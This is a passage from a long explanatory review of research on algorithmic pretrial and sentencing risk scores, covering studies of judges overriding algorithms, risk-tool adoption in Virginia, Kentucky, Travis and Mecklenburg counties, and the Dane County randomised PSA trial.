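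The court ran day and night, and judges covered it in shifts. Which judge a defendant got therefore depended on the schedule, and among people who came up at the same kind of time, lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. This lets researchers estimate what they cannot observe in four steps:

1. Choose a cutoff on the risk score and keep only the defendants at or below it. For example, keep everyone the algorithm recommends releasing, who are 84.5 percent of all defendants.
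2. For each judge, work out what share of this group the judge released, and what share of those released went on to misconduct.
3. Plot the judges on a graph, draw the best-fitting straight line through them, and read off the misconduct rate where the line reaches 100 percent released.
4. Repeat for other cutoffs.

The third step works because when a judge releases everyone in the group, all of their outcomes are observed. Her skill also doesn't affect the result, since she is not choosing between people. Because all the judges see similar defendants, the algorithm would have the same misconduct rate as her if it released that whole group. Few judges release everyone, but many come close, so the line usually has to be extended only a short distance.

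For the group the algorithm recommends releasing, the line ends at a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for nine cutoffs. The misconduct rate ranged from 11.5 percent if the algorithm released the safest 69 percent of defendants to 14.7 percent if it released everyone. The researchers joined these points to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate in between.

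### Separating skill from leniency

A judge can override a recommendation for two reasons. She may agree with the algorithm about who is riskier but want to release more or fewer people, or she may disagree about who is riskier. Only the second kind of override is evidence of how well she predicts risk. Angelova and colleagues isolate it by comparing each judge with the algorithm when both release the same share of defendants. The judges in this table are invented, but the algorithm's rates are the study's estimates.

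| Judge | Share released | Misconduct among those released | Algorithm at the same release rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 74.9% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 0 |
| Baker | 95.1% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0 |
| Clark | 74.9% | 16.2% | 12.7% | +3.5 |
| Diaz | 95.1% | 13.0% | 14.5% | −1.5 |

Adams and Baker both release people in the order the algorithm would, but Baker releases more of them. A newspaper that ranked judges by the misconduct of the people they release would therefore put Adams well ahead of Baker. Whether Baker releases too many people is a question of values.

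Clark is as strict as Adams but gets worse results. Clark and the algorithm would each release 749 of every 1,000 defendants, but about 121 of the people Clark released would miss court or be arrested again, compared with 95 of those the algorithm released, so Clark is detaining the wrong people. Diaz releases as many people as Baker, but fewer of them miss court or are arrested again, so her overrides must draw on something the algorithm lacks.

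### Most judges do worse than the algorithm

On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, give or take about 1 point. The overall misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9 percent, so this is an increase of about 15 percent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have at their own release rates, and 10 percent did better. They also estimate that automating decisions at the same release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year.

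The 90 percent figure is partly the result of a statistical correction. In the raw estimates, 76 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Many judges handled too few cases for a reliable estimate, and since the average judge did much worse than the algorithm, a judge who appears to do slightly better is often an ordinary judge who got lucky. Correcting for this raises the share to 90 percent, with a margin of error of about 12 points. A different correction gives 92 percent.

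Nearly 70 percent of judges also did worse than chance. If a court released people by lottery, their expected misconduct rate would match the rate for all defendants, which the study estimates at 14.7 percent. The rate among people judges released was higher, at 15.9 percent. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the rate but increased the number of incidents, because about 1,950 more people would be free each year and, by the study's figures, roughly 170 of them would miss court or be arrested again. Angelova and colleagues value the extra earnings and benefits for those released at $58 million a year.

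This comparison with chance is the least secure of the main findings, with a margin of error of about 28 points. Without the adjustment for the time of the shift, the share of judges doing worse than chance falls from 69 to 41 percent, and for missed court dates alone it is 20 percent. The finding also implies, oddly, that the people judges detained were less risky than those they released. If 15.9 percent of the people released got into trouble but the rate for all defendants is 14.7 percent, only about 9 percent of those detained would have got into trouble if released. Yet many of them had long records and a recommendation to detain. If the true rate for all defendants were 16.7 percent, which is within the margin of error, the figure for those detained would be about 21 percent, and the judges would have done better than chance.

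### What the better judges do differently

To find out what separates good judges from bad ones, Angelova and colleagues split them into 19 who were more likely to beat the algorithm and 43 who probably did not. The 19 include judges whose results were uncertain, so they are not the same group as the "10 percent". As a group, the 19 had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm, while the other 43 had 3.5 points more. Some of that difference is luck, because the study used the same cases to group the judges and to measure their results.

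The better judges and the others overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts in the score in much the same way. To confirm this, Angelova and colleagues trained one model per group to imitate its decisions using only those facts. The two models performed almost identically, both slightly worse than the original algorithm. The better judges had 1.7 points less misconduct than their model, while the others had about 2.8 points more than theirs. So the difference between the groups must come from facts that the algorithm does not use, which the paper calls private information, or from noise.

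Some of this information was in the written report. Compared with the better judges, the weaker judges were harder on people with an out-of-state address, which Angelova and colleagues say does not predict misconduct very well. They were also more lenient towards people charged with violent offenses against adults, a charge that does predict it. In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race. Their decisions also had smaller racial gaps among defendants who posed the same risk.

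The weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for people with the same risk score. Money bail sorts people partly by whether they can pay, and the report gave judges no information about a defendant's finances. A judge who guesses wrong about what a defendant can pay may jail a low-risk person who is poor or release a high-risk person who has money. Money bail also makes it harder to tell which releases were deliberate overrides. Of the people released despite a recommendation to detain, 82 percent had first received money bail, and some of their judges may have meant to keep them in jail but set bail too low.

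The better judges more often ordered supervision, drug treatment or no contact with a victim. Angelova and colleagues treat this as a sign that these judges understood what defendants needed. But supervision or treatment may itself prevent misconduct, in which case a judge who orders it will have better results even if she is no better at choosing whom to release. The study cannot fully separate these two explanations.

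Judges also reacted to crimes unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a judge had a case in which someone already on release had been arrested for a homicide, rape or similar crime, the judge's release rate for everyone else fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then returned to normal. Usually another judge had released the person arrested. The drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white ones. The drop appeared among the weaker judges but not the better ones, although the difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

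Angelova and colleagues interpret this dip as an overreaction to a vivid event. Fear of blame, as in Albright's liability theory, would also produce it.

Of the personal characteristics the study checked, only past work in law enforcement was clearly related to judges' performance. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Experience, sex, race, party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor made no clear difference.

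### How consistent are judges?

If many overrides are noise, bail decisions should look inconsistent in other courts too. Manchanda and colleagues examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, from 2020 to 2025. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which lets a person go home without paying, and a secured bond, which requires money. The study compares each magistrate's decisions with that magistrate's other decisions and with those of the other magistrates, but not with a risk tool.

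For each magistrate, the researchers built a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the defendant is under 25 or was already on release. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85 percent of decisions, so most of their decisions fit a set of rules, whether or not they knew it.

That figure overstates how well the trees predict decisions, because the researchers had first removed the cases that no good tree could predict, about 18 percent of the total. If a tree matches 85 percent of the remaining 82 percent, it accounts for about 70 percent of all decisions. When the researchers read the court forms for 100 of the removed cases, every one involved a mistake on the form, a record from another county, or a detail missing from the data. In one pair, both men faced the same charge of assaulting a family member.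 One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate released him on a personal bond. The other had beaten his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and he had to pay. A formula based only on the charge would have treated the two men alike, and courts want to keep judges for cases like this.

But the magistrates followed different rules. In pairs of similar cases, a single magistrate made the same decision about 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. The decision trees for two of the magistrates gave different decisions for 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or under. Details missing from the data could explain why a magistrate sometimes decides similar cases differently, but they affect comparisons between magistrates equally, so they cannot easily explain the drop from 76 to 55 percent.

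Manchanda and colleagues found that whether a defendant was released depended heavily on which magistrate was working that day. They did not measure whether released defendants came back to court, so they cannot say which magistrates were right.

### What if judges have other aims?

The override study scores judges on misconduct alone. Suppose a judge has room to release one more person. Our theft defendant has a 25 percent chance of misconduct and looks after a sick parent. Another man has a 20 percent chance, and nobody depends on him. If the judge releases the theft defendant, expected misconduct is 5 percentage points higher than if she had released the other man, and the study would count this as poor prediction. But she may have predicted both risks perfectly and decided that the parent's care mattered more.

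In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law let judges consider a fact only if it bore on the risk of misconduct. A judge who released our defendant for his parent's sake would have failed at the task the law set, even if she had predicted his risk accurately.

Judges did even worse on violent arrests alone, with 94 percent doing worse than the algorithm. This result matters because a judge who accepts a few more missed hearings to prevent violence would look bad on the combined measure. Weighting each offence by its estimated cost to society gave 91 percent. When Angelova and colleagues looked separately at groups of defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. This makes it unlikely that judges were simply favouring one of these groups. The study did not check this for parents, carers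 or people with jobs.

The 90 percent figure would mean much less where the law gives judges more aims. Wisconsin tells commissioners to weigh the gravity of the charge as well as the risk, and sentencing judges also consider punishment. Angelova and colleagues say this makes their method hard to apply to sentencing.

Judges may also have good reason to pursue wider aims than the law allows. Dobbie and Yang, two of the same economists, conclude elsewhere that detention reduces missed court dates, but not by enough to justify the economic harm to the people detained. If that harm is much greater for people with jobs, a court trying to minimize total harm would not release people strictly in order of risk. The algorithm would then be the wrong benchmark, even if it predicted risk well.

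### How far to trust the extrapolation

Everything rests on estimates for people whom judges did not release, so it helps to ask how wrong those estimates would have to be. A rough calculation is possible without the straight line. Judges released 88 percent of the people the algorithm recommended releasing, and about 14.4 percent of those got into trouble. The algorithm would also have released the other 12 percent. For its misconduct rate to be as high as the judges' 15.9 percent, about 27 percent of those extra people would have had to get into trouble:

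0.88 × 14.4 + 0.12 × 27 ≈ 15.9.

(The algorithm's release rate is 84.5 percent in this calculation and the judges' is 83, so the comparison is close but not exact.)

Judges would match the algorithm if the low-risk people they detained were almost twice as likely to commit misconduct as the low-risk people they released. This is possible, since those they detained had nearly twice as many past arrests, and about half were on probation or parole, compared with 18 percent of those they released. But the evidence for the extrapolation is that judges who released nearly all low-risk people did not have noticeably more misconduct, even though they should have if the people other judges detained were so risky.

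The straight-line estimate could still mislead if the most lenient judges are also the most skilled. The defendants they release would then have low misconduct rates because these judges choose well, so the line would end too low and make the algorithm look better than it is. To rely less on the line, Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, then assumed that everyone that judge detained would have committed misconduct if released. Under that assumption, 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they used a curved line instead, the figure was 98 percent.

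In this court, the sophistication of the algorithm mattered less than whether judges could override it. A machine learning model of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues used cut misconduct by only another 0.4 points, while overrides added 2.4 points.

Other research supports a weaker version of the result. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This does not conflict with the 90 percent figure, because the estimate is a minimum and concerns how judges use characteristics such as age and race, not whether their overrides outperform a tool.

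The larger doubt is whether the finding applies to other courts, since a result from the randomised trial in Dane County appears to conflict with it. Commissioners there heard from a prosecutor and a public defender before deciding, while judges in the mid-Atlantic city had usually decided from a report. Judges who learn more about a defendant have more opportunity to improve on a score.

### Can a court find its good judges in advance?

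If a court knew which judges beat the algorithm, it could let them override it freely and restrict overrides by the others. Judges' skill seems to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted 1 point more misconduct than under the algorithm, the later cases had about 0.7 points more on average. If the differences between judges were all luck, the earlier cases would not have helped predict the later ones.

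Identifying which judges beat the algorithm is much harder. The average judge in the study released about 500 people in three and a half years. With misconduct at around 16 percent, chance could move that judge's rate by about 3 points in either direction, twice the 1.5-point advantage of the better group. Cutting the margin of error to 1.5 points would take about 2,300 released defendants, or some 15 years at the same pace. Angelova and colleagues therefore report the share of judges who beat the algorithm and do not rank individual judges.

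A court could instead try to use judges' backgrounds to decide who may override the algorithm, but past police work explains only about 4 percent of the variation in which judges were in the better group. Barring former officers from overriding would restrict some good judges and still let most of the bad ones override.

Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts to consider, giving them regular feedback on the people they released, and adding the most useful facts to the algorithm. A court could do any of these without knowing who its best judges are. The researchers did not test whether any of them works, but a court could test the training by randomly choosing which judges receive it first.

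## What changed when courts adopted risk scores

To learn what changed when a court adopted a risk tool, researchers compare the court before and after the tool arrived, or compare cases the tool covered with similar cases it did not. The override study could not measure this change because its judges had a risk tool throughout. Researchers have made these comparisons in Virginia, Kentucky, Travis County in Texas and Mecklenburg County in North Carolina, all of which wanted to lock up fewer people.

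### Virginia: a tick on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the state set a goal of keeping 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Its new sentencing commission built a risk tool to choose those offenders, tested an early version in six court circuits, and launched a revised one statewide on July 1, 2002.

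The tool covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who had no violent record and for whom Virginia's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A prosecutor or probation officer added up points for age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. If the total fell below a cut-off, they ticked the box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The alternative was probation or another sentence without custody for someone facing jail, and probation or a shorter stay in jail for someone facing prison. The state calls both diversion.

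If a Virginia court convicts our 22-year-old of felony theft, he gets 13 points for being under 30. A man with five or more earlier jail or prison terms gets nine points for them.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentences in response to the tool, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Their 2019 working paper of the same title compared people on either side of the cut-off. Those who scored just too high to get the tick were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison. Their sentences were also about 1.75 months longer, against an average of 10.7 months (Stevenson and Doleac, *Online Appendix*, 2023).

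Stevenson and Doleac found no jump in age, race, prior convictions or recommended sentence between defendants just below the cut-off and those just above it. Such differences should have appeared if officials had lowered favoured defendants' scores to get them under the cut-off, which would have made this comparison misleading.

To measure the tool's overall effect, they compared the change in sentences for eligible defendants with the change for other felony defendants, using about 65,000 cases from the two years before and the two years after July 2002. Relative to the others, eligible defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 1 percentage point, their sentences lengthened by about 4 percent, and their rate of new felony convictions within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points. None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for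 a fall in incarceration of at most about 0.7 percentage points, far short of the state's goal.

The tick made judges more lenient without reducing incarceration. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this to judges also responding to a missing tick. The state had asked only for lower sentences for low-scoring defendants. After the tool arrived, sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores, but rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest.

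The main threat to this result is that something else may have changed drug, larceny and fraud sentences in July 2002. The commission kept detailed records of its policies, and Stevenson and Doleac found only one other change at that time, which gave officials easier access to juvenile records in every kind of case. The result also depends slightly on the comparison group. Sentences rose by a statistically significant 6 percent when the comparison group included only drug, larceny and fraud defendants who were ineligible for the tool. Sentences did not fall relative to any comparison group in the appendix. Officials never scored about 30 percent of the people who appeared eligible, often because the prosecutor had already agreed to a sentence in a plea bargain. The estimates therefore understate the effect the tool would have if everyone got a score.

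The evidence on reoffending is less consistent. The 2019 working paper reported a small but statistically significant rise in new convictions. The 0.8-point estimate in the appendix is not significant, but it grows to 1.6 points and becomes significant when the three years are counted from release instead of sentencing. New felony charges show no clear change from either starting point. These results are fairly good evidence that the tool did not noticeably reduce reoffending, but much weaker evidence that it increased it.

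### When Virginia's judges departed from the advice

Judges followed 44 percent of the recommendations for diversion and overrode the rest. A recommendation widened the range of sentences that complied with the guidelines, so a judge could either divert the defendant or impose the ordinary sentence without giving a written reason.

The tool never recommended harsher treatment for a nonviolent offender, so judges could override it only by being harsher than it recommended. They could depart from the underlying guidelines in either direction, and did so in about 20 percent of all felony cases. Harsher and more lenient departures were about equally common.

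Sentences differed by age, sex and race among defendants with the same judge, risk score and recommended sentence. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23 percent shorter than older defendants did. Women's sentences were about 12 percent shorter than men's, and Black defendants' sentences were about 12 percent longer than those of other defendants.

Part of the leniency towards young defendants could come from how the score is calculated. If a 22-year-old and a 45-year-old have the same total, the younger man got more of his points from his age and fewer from his record, so a judge who cares mostly about the record will treat him more leniently. But the comparison is between defendants with the same recommended sentence, which already reflects much of the record. Stevenson and Doleac think the judges were following a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy, because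 young people are more impulsive and less to blame. Youth is also one of the best predictors of reoffending, so a judge could know exactly how risky our 22-year-old theft defendant was and still decide that someone his age should not go to prison.

The tool still made things worse for young people, whose chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants and whose sentences lengthened by about 12 percent. Stevenson and Doleac simulated a court that always followed the tool's advice, to see what the judges' leniency had prevented. They had to choose what diversion would mean for someone facing prison. In the first simulated column below, everyone recommended for diversion avoids custody, while in the second, those facing prison spend 12 months in jail.

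| Change after July 2002 | What happened | Strict adherence, no custody | Strict adherence, 12 months in jail for those facing prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | No clear change | −19 points | −7 points |
| Sentence length | No clear change | −40% | −12% |
| Chance of jail or prison, under-23s relative to older defendants | +4 points | +12 points | +8 points |
| Sentence length, under-23s relative to older defendants | +12% | +42% | +23% |
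| Sentence length, Black defendants relative to others | No clear change | +18% | No clear change |

If judges had strictly followed the tool, the state would have come much closer to its goal, but the gap between young and old would have widened two to three times as much as the tool widened it in practice. Some of the people diverted would probably also have committed crimes that custody prevented, since Stevenson and Doleac found that locking people up reduced their new convictions over the following seven years.

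Statewide, the gap in sentences between Black defendants and others did not clearly change, though the margin of error includes a 12 percent increase. But the gap grew in the courts where judges responded most to the tick. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to get a tick than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence, mostly because of differences in past incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. Judges in those courts also widened the gap by sentencing Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

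### Longer sentences on paper, shorter ones in court

Virginia had introduced a separate tool for sex offenders a year earlier, on July 1, 2001. It could only make the recommended sentence harsher. If a defendant's score passed one of three cut-offs, the top of the recommended range rose by 50, 100 or 300 percent.

Judges responded to the first cut-off as the state intended, giving people who scored just above it sentences about 34 percent longer than people who scored just below it. But among all people convicted of rape, the chance of jail or prison fell by 5 percentage points after courts adopted the tool, and sentences became about 24 percent shorter.

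Stevenson and Doleac prefer an explanation they call the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. A judge who is lenient to a sex offender takes a large political risk, but can cite a low score if the man offends again. Several judges said this in interviews with them. Stevenson and Doleac doubted that the tool had taught judges that these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought, because the score only ranked defendants against each other and gave no likelihood of reoffending.

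This explanation applies Albright's liability theory to another setting, and it accounts for a result that nobody intended. But it is less certain than the findings on nonviolent offenders, because sex offenders were only 3 percent of the cases, the analysis appeared in the 2019 working paper, and the abstract of the 2024 article does not mention it.

### Kentucky: release without bail, for a while

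Albright used Kentucky's 2011 law, which advised judges to release most defendants without money bail, to separate the effect of advice from that of prediction. In a broader 2018 study of the same law, Megan Stevenson had already examined what happened to bail decisions and misconduct across the state and whether the changes lasted.

In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). This fits Albright's later estimate. If about 90 percent of defendants were low or moderate risk, and their rate rose by 15 points while everyone else's stayed the same, the overall rise would be 13.5 points (0.9 × 15).

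By the start of 2016, more than half of the rise had disappeared, even though the recommendation was still in place. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased after courts adopted risk scores, according to a summary in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018), which also presents separate results from Texas. Racial gaps in bail widened too. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this largely to judges in some regions following the advice more than judges in others.

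Stevenson followed outcomes month by month before and after the change. The weakness of this method is that everyone in Kentucky came under the new law on the same day. The law also replaced arrests with citations for many misdemeanors, which took some of the least serious cases out of bail hearings. The remaining cases were probably somewhat riskier on average, so part of the rise in misconduct could reflect who came before the judges. The change in case mix explains the erosion less well, because the mix changed at the start and judges drifted back over the next four and a half years.

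### Travis County: two months

Travis County, which includes Austin and had more than 1.2 million people, adopted its first research-based risk score in early 2013. It chose the Ohio Risk Assessment System's pretrial tool, which researchers at the University of Cincinnati had validated. A pretrial officer interviewed each arrested person and scored age, missed court dates, past jail time, employment, housing stability and drug abuse. The total put the person in a low, moderate or high risk category. If the officer recommended release, the recommendation went to a judge.

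The county wanted judges to grant more non-financial bonds, which let people go home without paying.

On January 14, 2013, the county abruptly went from scoring very few people to scoring about 80 percent. Sloan and colleagues treated the date as a cut-off. People booked on January 12 should be much like people booked on January 15, except that most of the later group got a score. The county had not advertised the date, so nobody could have timed an arrest around it.

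In the published version of the study, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) report that non-financial bonds rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, both in relative terms. In the working paper, the equivalent figures are roughly 3 to 5 more people in every 100 getting a non-financial bond and about 3 fewer spending more than two days in jail. Neither effect lasted beyond two months.

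The effects were two to three times larger for poor defendants than for others, as one would expect if the tool helped people who could not have paid. This difference could still be due to chance.

New arrests for violent crimes did not increase. New arrests for nonviolent crimes may have increased by about 1 for every 100 defendants, but small changes to the method affect whether this estimate is statistically significant. The study counted arrests among all defendants, including those still in jail, so an increase of this size would mean about one additional nonviolent arrest for every three additional people the county kept out of detention. That would be a substantial harm, but the true increase could also be close to zero.

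A study that uses a date as its cut-off can be skewed by anything else that happens around that date. Sloan and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis for 910 earlier dates on which the county had changed nothing. About 2 percent of those dates showed a larger rise in non-financial bonds than the real date, and about 4 percent showed a larger fall in detention. Chance is therefore an unlikely but not negligible explanation. Bond information was missing for about a tenth of defendants, but no more often after the switch than before.

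The two-month limit on the effect is less certain than the initial jump. The method gives a credible estimate only for people booked close to the switch, and Sloan and colleagues describe their evidence on later months as suggestive. Something unrelated to the tool could have made judges stricter that March. But the figures show no visible step, which a strong and lasting effect would have produced.

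### Mecklenburg County: change before the score arrived

Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, began using the PSA in June 2014. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019), written for the research organisation MDRC, studied the change using 93,950 cases from 2012 to 2015.

The researchers used a method called an interrupted time series. They calculated the share of people detained in each month before June 2014, projected the trend forward, and compared the projection with the actual share. They did the same for other outcomes. They looked mainly at cases that began in December 2014, because the new system was fully in place by then and the projection did not yet have to extend far.

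The court released more people than expected from the earlier trend and used money bail less. Missed court dates and new charges did not appear to rise, even though a larger share of defendants now faced felony charges. Guilty pleas and convictions fell. Redcross and colleagues suggest that people who are already free have less reason to plead guilty, because for those in jail a plea can be the quickest way out.

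Redcross and colleagues conclude that the information in the PSA, Arnold Ventures' tool, could have had at most a small effect on release conditions in Mecklenburg, because most of the change happened at the magistrate's stage, before the PSA report was prepared. A magistrate made the first decision about release just after the arrest. Pretrial staff later prepared the report, which a judge saw at the first appearance hearing. If the magistrate released our theft defendant on a written promise to return to court, he would have left the building before the report existed.

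Mecklenburg County had been training magistrates, judges and court staff in pretrial release around the time it adopted the tool, and leadership changes soon afterwards led to further policy changes. Any of these could have made magistrates more lenient. The county had also used a different risk tool since 2011, so even a perfect version of the study would measure the effect of replacing one tool with another, not the effect of having a tool at all.

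Smith (2019), in *Study*, a summary for the University of North Carolina's School of Government, says the result was no "significant" increase in missed court dates or new criminal activity. Redcross and colleagues did not report statistical significance, because outcomes had varied too much from month to month before the reform for the projections to be reliable enough. They found that misconduct did not visibly depart from its trend.

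### Why the effects were small or short-lived

In Kentucky, the rise in release shrank while the recommendation stayed in force, which suggests that judges went back to old habits. The results from Travis County suggest the same, and judges in Virginia appeared to use the scores less over time. But this doesn't explain why judges went back. Sloan and colleagues suggest that training made people in Travis County enthusiastic about the scores for a few weeks, or that the novelty wore off. Pretrial officers may also have contributed to the decline in the effect, because they decided which release recommendations to send and could have become more cautious. A court could test these explanations by tracking how often officers recommend release and by repeating the training to see whether the effect comes back.

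Virginia provides the best evidence that judges have aims other than preventing crime. If judges there had ignored the tool at random, people under 23 would not have received consistently shorter sentences. Stevenson and Doleac argue that bail researchers, including Kleinberg and colleagues, may have mistaken mercy towards young defendants for poor prediction. This worry is reasonable, but it applies less to the override study by Angelova and colleagues, which checked young and old defendants separately and found that most judges did worse than the algorithm in each group. Judges also have more lawful reasons to be merciful in sentencing than in bail decisions.

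The scores may have been too inaccurate to help. Virginia's nonviolent tool had an AUC of 0.579, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine learning model with far more information, including race, and it reached only 0.591. The low accuracy was therefore mostly due to the difficulty of predicting reoffending among people with fairly similar records, rather than a badly designed checklist.

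Risk scores can reduce crime very little when they predict weakly and judges follow them only some of the time. As a rough illustration, suppose half of Virginia's defendants got the tick. The 6-point gap at the cut-off might mean that judges locked up 3 fewer in every 100 people with a tick and 3 more in every 100 without one. Suppose also, using invented rates, that 15 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second would be reconvicted if free. Among 200 defendants, the change would prevent 0.75 reconvictions and allow 0.45, a net gain of 0.3, or 0.15 per 100 defendants. The study could not have detected a gain that small, because its margin of error is about 1 per 100.

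Judges' 56 percent override rate and their harsher treatment of people not recommended for alternative sentences explain Virginia's failure to reduce incarceration better than the inaccuracy of the risk scores does. If judges had followed every recommendation for an alternative sentence, incarceration would have fallen even if the commission had made those recommendations at random.

Reforms introduced alongside a tool can make it look effective when it is not. Mecklenburg is the clearest case. Kentucky's law combined a duty to consider the risk level with advice on release and new rules for police, and Travis County trained its staff at about the time it introduced the scores. Virginia made the fewest other changes when it introduced its tool, and the tool's net effects on incarceration and reoffending were indistinguishable from zero. Redcross and colleagues write that only a randomised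 trial could show whether the PSA itself caused what they observed in Mecklenburg. Dane County was running such a trial by then.

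## The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

Dane County's courts started using the PSA in April 2017. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, cases were randomly assigned so that the people in the courtroom saw the PSA at some defendants' first hearings and not at others. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School designed the trial with the county and followed each case for two years. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe it as the first real-world randomised trial they know of to test how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal cases.

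The county hoped for fewer missed hearings, fewer new arrests, less time in jail and fairer treatment of Black defendants. Local campaigners had claimed that 48 percent of the people in its custody were Black, in a county where 5 or 6 percent of residents were. In the Dane County Community Justice Council's press release *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), Carlo Esqueda, who ran the court clerk's office, explained the decision to hold a trial. He said that without local testing, the results of a reform "may be unforeseen and unexpected".

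### Even and odd case numbers

A clerk numbered new cases in sequence. The commissioner, the prosecutor and the public defender each got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record they were based on if the case number was even, and no printout if it was odd. Only the clerk knew which number would come next, so a prosecutor could not time a charge to get a printout or avoid one.

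The lab chose this method partly because it could not break down. Hearings followed one another quickly, and any confusion might have kept someone in jail who was about to go home. The court clerk usually read the case number aloud at the start of the hearing, so everyone in the room could notice a missing printout, and the assessors' software blocked printing in odd-numbered cases. Greiner and colleagues are confident that all but a handful of cases got their randomly assigned treatment. The two groups were very similar. The average age was 33.8 with the PSA and 33.6 without it, and about 70 percent of each group faced a felony charge.

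The drawback was that the trial randomised hearings rather than people. A man might have an even number when arrested in June and an odd one when arrested again in September. A commissioner who remembered the first printout would then know roughly what the second would have shown. In three later trials in another state, the lab randomised people instead.

The trial tested the effect of giving the PSA to the whole courtroom, not the effect of a judge reading a score alone. The commissioner often asked the lawyers to explain why their requests differed from the printout, and if nobody else mentioned the printout, the assessor in the courtroom frequently did. The printout could also change a decision by changing the prosecutor's mind, because the commissioner usually ordered a signature bond when the prosecutor agreed to one.

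### Mostly one commissioner

According to Greiner and colleagues, one commissioner, Jason Hanson, held the "overwhelming majority" of these hearings throughout the period of random assignment. In the summary of the final report, Danser and colleagues refer to "commissioners" without saying how many there were, but they cover the same period. The interim and final results therefore mostly describe how one man used the PSA. With thousands of hearings, the trial can measure Hanson's response to the PSA precisely, but it can't show how another commissioner would have responded.

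Hanson told the researchers that he started with the printout's failure-to-appear score and any recent missed hearings, then checked whether the person already had a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know. Next he looked at the new-arrest score. He paid little attention to the violence flag or the recommendation. He suspected that the recommendation came from a debate about community standards that officials had not had time to prepare for.

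Hanson still liked the PSA, calling it "the best tool I have", and believed it improved his decisions. In December 2019, before anyone had results to share, Greiner asked what he would say if the printout turned out to have no effect on missed hearings, new arrests or time in jail. Hanson said he would be "astonished".

Hanson also thought he had become better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. This is plausible, because the PSA uses only nine facts and he could look up much of a person's record on the computer beside him. If he applied what he had learned to the odd-numbered cases, the two groups became more alike, and the trial understates the difference between a court that uses the PSA and one that never has.

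### The first year's data

Greiner and colleagues published interim results in August 2020, covering 2,262 hearings from the first 12 months, with one year of follow-up. They estimated that this was roughly a fifth of the information they would eventually have, and warned readers not to draw firm conclusions from it.

Hanson and any colleagues gave signature bonds in 68.9 percent of cases with the PSA and 71.1 percent of cases without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with the PSA, signature bonds were more common at a new-arrest score of 2 and less common at scores of 4, 5 and 6, and these opposite changes partly offset each other in the average.

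The trial found no significant difference in missed hearings, new arrests, jail days or racial fairness, but the margins of error were wide. The researchers could not rule out a rise or fall of 3.5 percentage points in the share of people who missed court, or a change in jail time of anywhere from 10.5 fewer days per case to 2.9 more.

The interim report described as strong the PSA's effect on the variation in bail amounts, which it cut by about half. This finding probably deserves less weight than it received. The report measured variation by the variance, which squares each bond's distance from the average, so a few very large bonds can dominate it. The largest bond in the data was $1 million. A single bond of that size adds about half of the gap in variance between the two groups of 1,131 cases, so two in the same group would be enough to produce the gap. Danser and colleagues do not repeat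 the finding in their summary.

Imai and colleagues analysed the same year but kept only each person's first hearing, which left 1,891 cases. They saw signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores. With the PSA, 84 percent of women got a signature bond, compared with 79 percent without it. But only 400 of the cases involved women, so a gap of that size could be due to chance.

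### The final results

The lab presented the final report to the county in January 2024. It covers all 30 months of hearings and two years of follow-up. Danser and colleagues again found that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. They give the figures for people with a new-arrest score of 5, the same score as our theft defendant.

| Decision at a new-arrest score of 5 | With the PSA | Without the PSA | Difference |
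|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% | −13 points |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% | +11 points |
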